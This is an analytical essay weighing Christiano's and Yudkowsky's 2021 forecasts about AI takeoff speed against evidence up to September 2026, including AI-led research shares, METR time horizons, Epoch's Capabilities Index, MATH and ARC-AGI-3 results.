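Christiano's most important forecast for takeoff was that AI would double the speed of AI research while the world was still recognisable. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Christiano gave no date, so this doesn't refute him, but it means Anthropic had not yet reached his first milestone.

Yet AI was already doing a large part of the work. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), the company said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to produce the first.

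These numbers are compatible with the lack of a twofold acceleration. Even if AI did its 26% of the work instantly, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast as before (1/0.74). AI would have to do at least half of the work to double the speed. Faster coding also helps less than it seems to, because other steps limit how much software gets finished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). In 2021, Cotra asked whether coding models would double programmers' productivity. On this evidence, they did if productivity is measured by coding activity, but not if it is measured by finished software.

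Anthropic's rising share is moderately good evidence for Christiano. Yudkowsky expected weird prototypes that would have automated little AI research, because earlier versions had been useless for it or big companies hadn't adopted them. At least one leading developer now uses such systems widely. Christiano had also conceded that a hard takeoff could happen if people refused to use AI for research and then suddenly changed their minds, which this adoption makes less likely.

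The intermediate stage could still be short. If the share that Claude leads followed an S-shaped curve and continued at its February-to-August pace, it would pass 90% within about six more months. Two data points from one company are far too few to support such a forecast, but they show that a gradual rise can be quick enough to leave little time for the years of intermediate growth that Christiano expected.

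Researchers have also measured the rate of software progress, which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2021. Christiano estimated that about a year of software progress was worth a doubling of computing power, while Yudkowsky put it at about three months near AGI. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, compared with twofold on Christiano's estimate and 16-fold on Yudkowsky's. Christiano was closer, but in Christiano and colleagues' transcript he also predicted that such requirements would usually fall by less than half each year, and for language models they probably fell faster.

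Christiano's claim about single innovations fared worse. He would have been very surprised if, within a few years, one clever idea had improved results more than a fourfold increase in spending on computing power would. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely used reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI judged in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) that on some benchmarks the method was as big an improvement as the transformer, which in translation had been equivalent to 10 to 100 times more computing power.

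Christiano could object that reasoning models took much work and combined several ideas, or that the gain was smaller on other benchmarks. But this result is probably the best evidence for Yudkowsky among the proposals that never became bets, because either man could have been proved right. It is weaker evidence for his belief that simply enlarging models would stop working until somebody found a major new architecture, because OpenAI changed how it trained the model and how long the model worked on each answer. Christiano had allowed for a change in the training objective.

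### Breaks in the trends

Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often measurable trends break. MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, provided an early test. In August 2021, professional forecasters working for Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, predicted the best AI score on it for each of the next four years. According to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), they expected the record to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, close to the 52% they had expected in 2025.

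Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, set the new record. It wrote out its working, tried each problem many times and chose its most common answer. Most of these techniques already existed, but nobody had combined them at such a scale. The benchmark was only a year old, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extend, and Christiano had said that neglected measures could improve quickly. Their error is evidence against confident extrapolation from little data more than against gradual progress in crowded fields.

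MATH is also a rough test of Christiano's claim, made on the first night of the 2021 discussion, that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the test, reported that a doctoral student in computer science who disliked mathematics scored about 40% and a three-time olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. AI passed the student's score in June 2022, and OpenAI reported about 95% for o1 in September 2024, so the crossing took a little over two years. Chess and Go programs had needed decades, which supports Yudkowsky's forecast that such crossings would get shorter, though this one still took years, as Christiano expected.

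Time horizons track progress over a wider range of difficulty. METR gives AI systems software tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but as of January 2026 it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, put the recent doubling time at about four months.

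By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-4, they would have reached just under two hours by then. The difference is about 2.7 doublings, or 19 months of progress at the older rate. METR later corrected its model, which lowers recent values by up to 20% but hardly changes the comparison.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had been rising about 90% faster since April 2024, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about eight. By September 2026, the faster rate had added about 17 points beyond the old trend, or two years of progress at the earlier rate. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 167 that month, compared with 125.8 for GPT-4.

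The table compares these leads using the method that AI Impacts applied to older technologies.

| Measure | Earlier expectation | What happened | Lead over the earlier expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52% in mid-2025 | 50% in mid-2022 | About 3 years, in a single step |
| Time horizon | Doubling every seven months | About 12 hours in February 2026 | About 19 months, over three years |
| Capabilities Index | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year since April 2024 | About 2 years, over 29 months |

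None of these leads is close to the ten years that AI Impacts required for a moderate discontinuity, or to Christiano's final estimate of ten years for AlphaZero. Only the lead on MATH appeared all at once. Time horizons and the index shifted to faster trends and stayed close to them.

On 5 November 2021, Yudkowsky described AGI as adding a missing gear, after which progress might start slowly, with people pushing it along, and then build on itself. He contrasted this with turning up a dial by 50%, so that everything happens 50% faster every year. The 2024 acceleration looks like a turn of the dial. Epoch AI later put the index's growth at 14 points a year since September 2024, so the rate rose once and then held roughly steady, whereas adding a missing gear should make it keep rising.

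However, because the index is an average, it can grow steadily even when scores on many of its benchmarks jump. One of those benchmarks is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on it rose from about 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, a week after Cotra had registered a much lower forecast. Steady improvement in perplexity was compatible with similar jumps in 2021.

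### ARC-AGI-3

The sharpest jump of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, which places an AI in unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of these environments. The best AI score at the benchmark's release in March was 0.5%, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports 30.16% for that model, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% for Astra, less than six months after the benchmark's release.

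Even this looks smooth if the score is treated as a chance of success and converted to odds, which were about 1 to 200 in March, 0.43 to 1 in late July and 1.7 to 1 in early September. The odds multiplied by about three each month until July and by 2.7 a month after that. Nobody could have known this rate in March, when there was only one point, and three results from two companies are weak support for any curve. The benchmark fits both Yudkowsky's remark in 2021 that people would always find smooth lines afterwards and Christiano's offer to forecast only measures that people were already tracking.

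The score also depends heavily on the software around the model. Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The difference came from the test conditions on a single day, so it doesn't measure the speed of progress. Comparing the March score with 99.9% would overstate the jump.

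The ARC-AGI-3 result is weak evidence for a discontinuity because the test was new. Developers had hardly worked on it when the first scores appeared, and rapid improvement on a neglected test once developers start working on it is consistent with both views. The result would be stronger evidence if the models' commercial usefulness had jumped at the same time, but the leading companies' combined revenue was growing about as fast as it had in 2025.

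### Which results separate the two views

Fast progress alone favours neither the gradual nor the discontinuous view. Christiano underestimated coding revenue, the effect of reasoning models and, most visibly, AI's olympiad results. All three errors suggest that he expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. But an AI industry can grow sixfold a year and still pass through every intermediate stage. His view fails if AI skips those stages, or passes through them too quickly for anyone to use the systems built along the way.

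So far AI has passed through intermediate stages. Coding assistants earned money when they could only complete lines, earned more when they could write programs, and now do part of the research on their successors. Several companies have comparable systems, and none has pulled far ahead. Christiano claimed that Yudkowsky overestimated DeepMind's advantage, and by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held the records on the Capabilities Index and ARC-AGI-3. A discontinuity view is compatible with all of this, but Yudkowsky's version gave less reason to expect it than the gradual view did, since he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep early systems from having much effect.

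Ordinary growth in world output, the steeper trends since 2024, and research not having doubled in speed by September 2026 were all consistent with both the gradual and discontinuous views. So were large changes in individual benchmarks, though Yudkowsky expected more of them. None of these results can settle whether a more capable system will suddenly depart from this pattern.

METR's time horizon, the best measure for that question, has become hard to interpret. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and METR would need new tasks to confirm it. If horizons began to rise much faster above 16 hours, METR could not distinguish that from a continuation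 of the trend with its current tasks.
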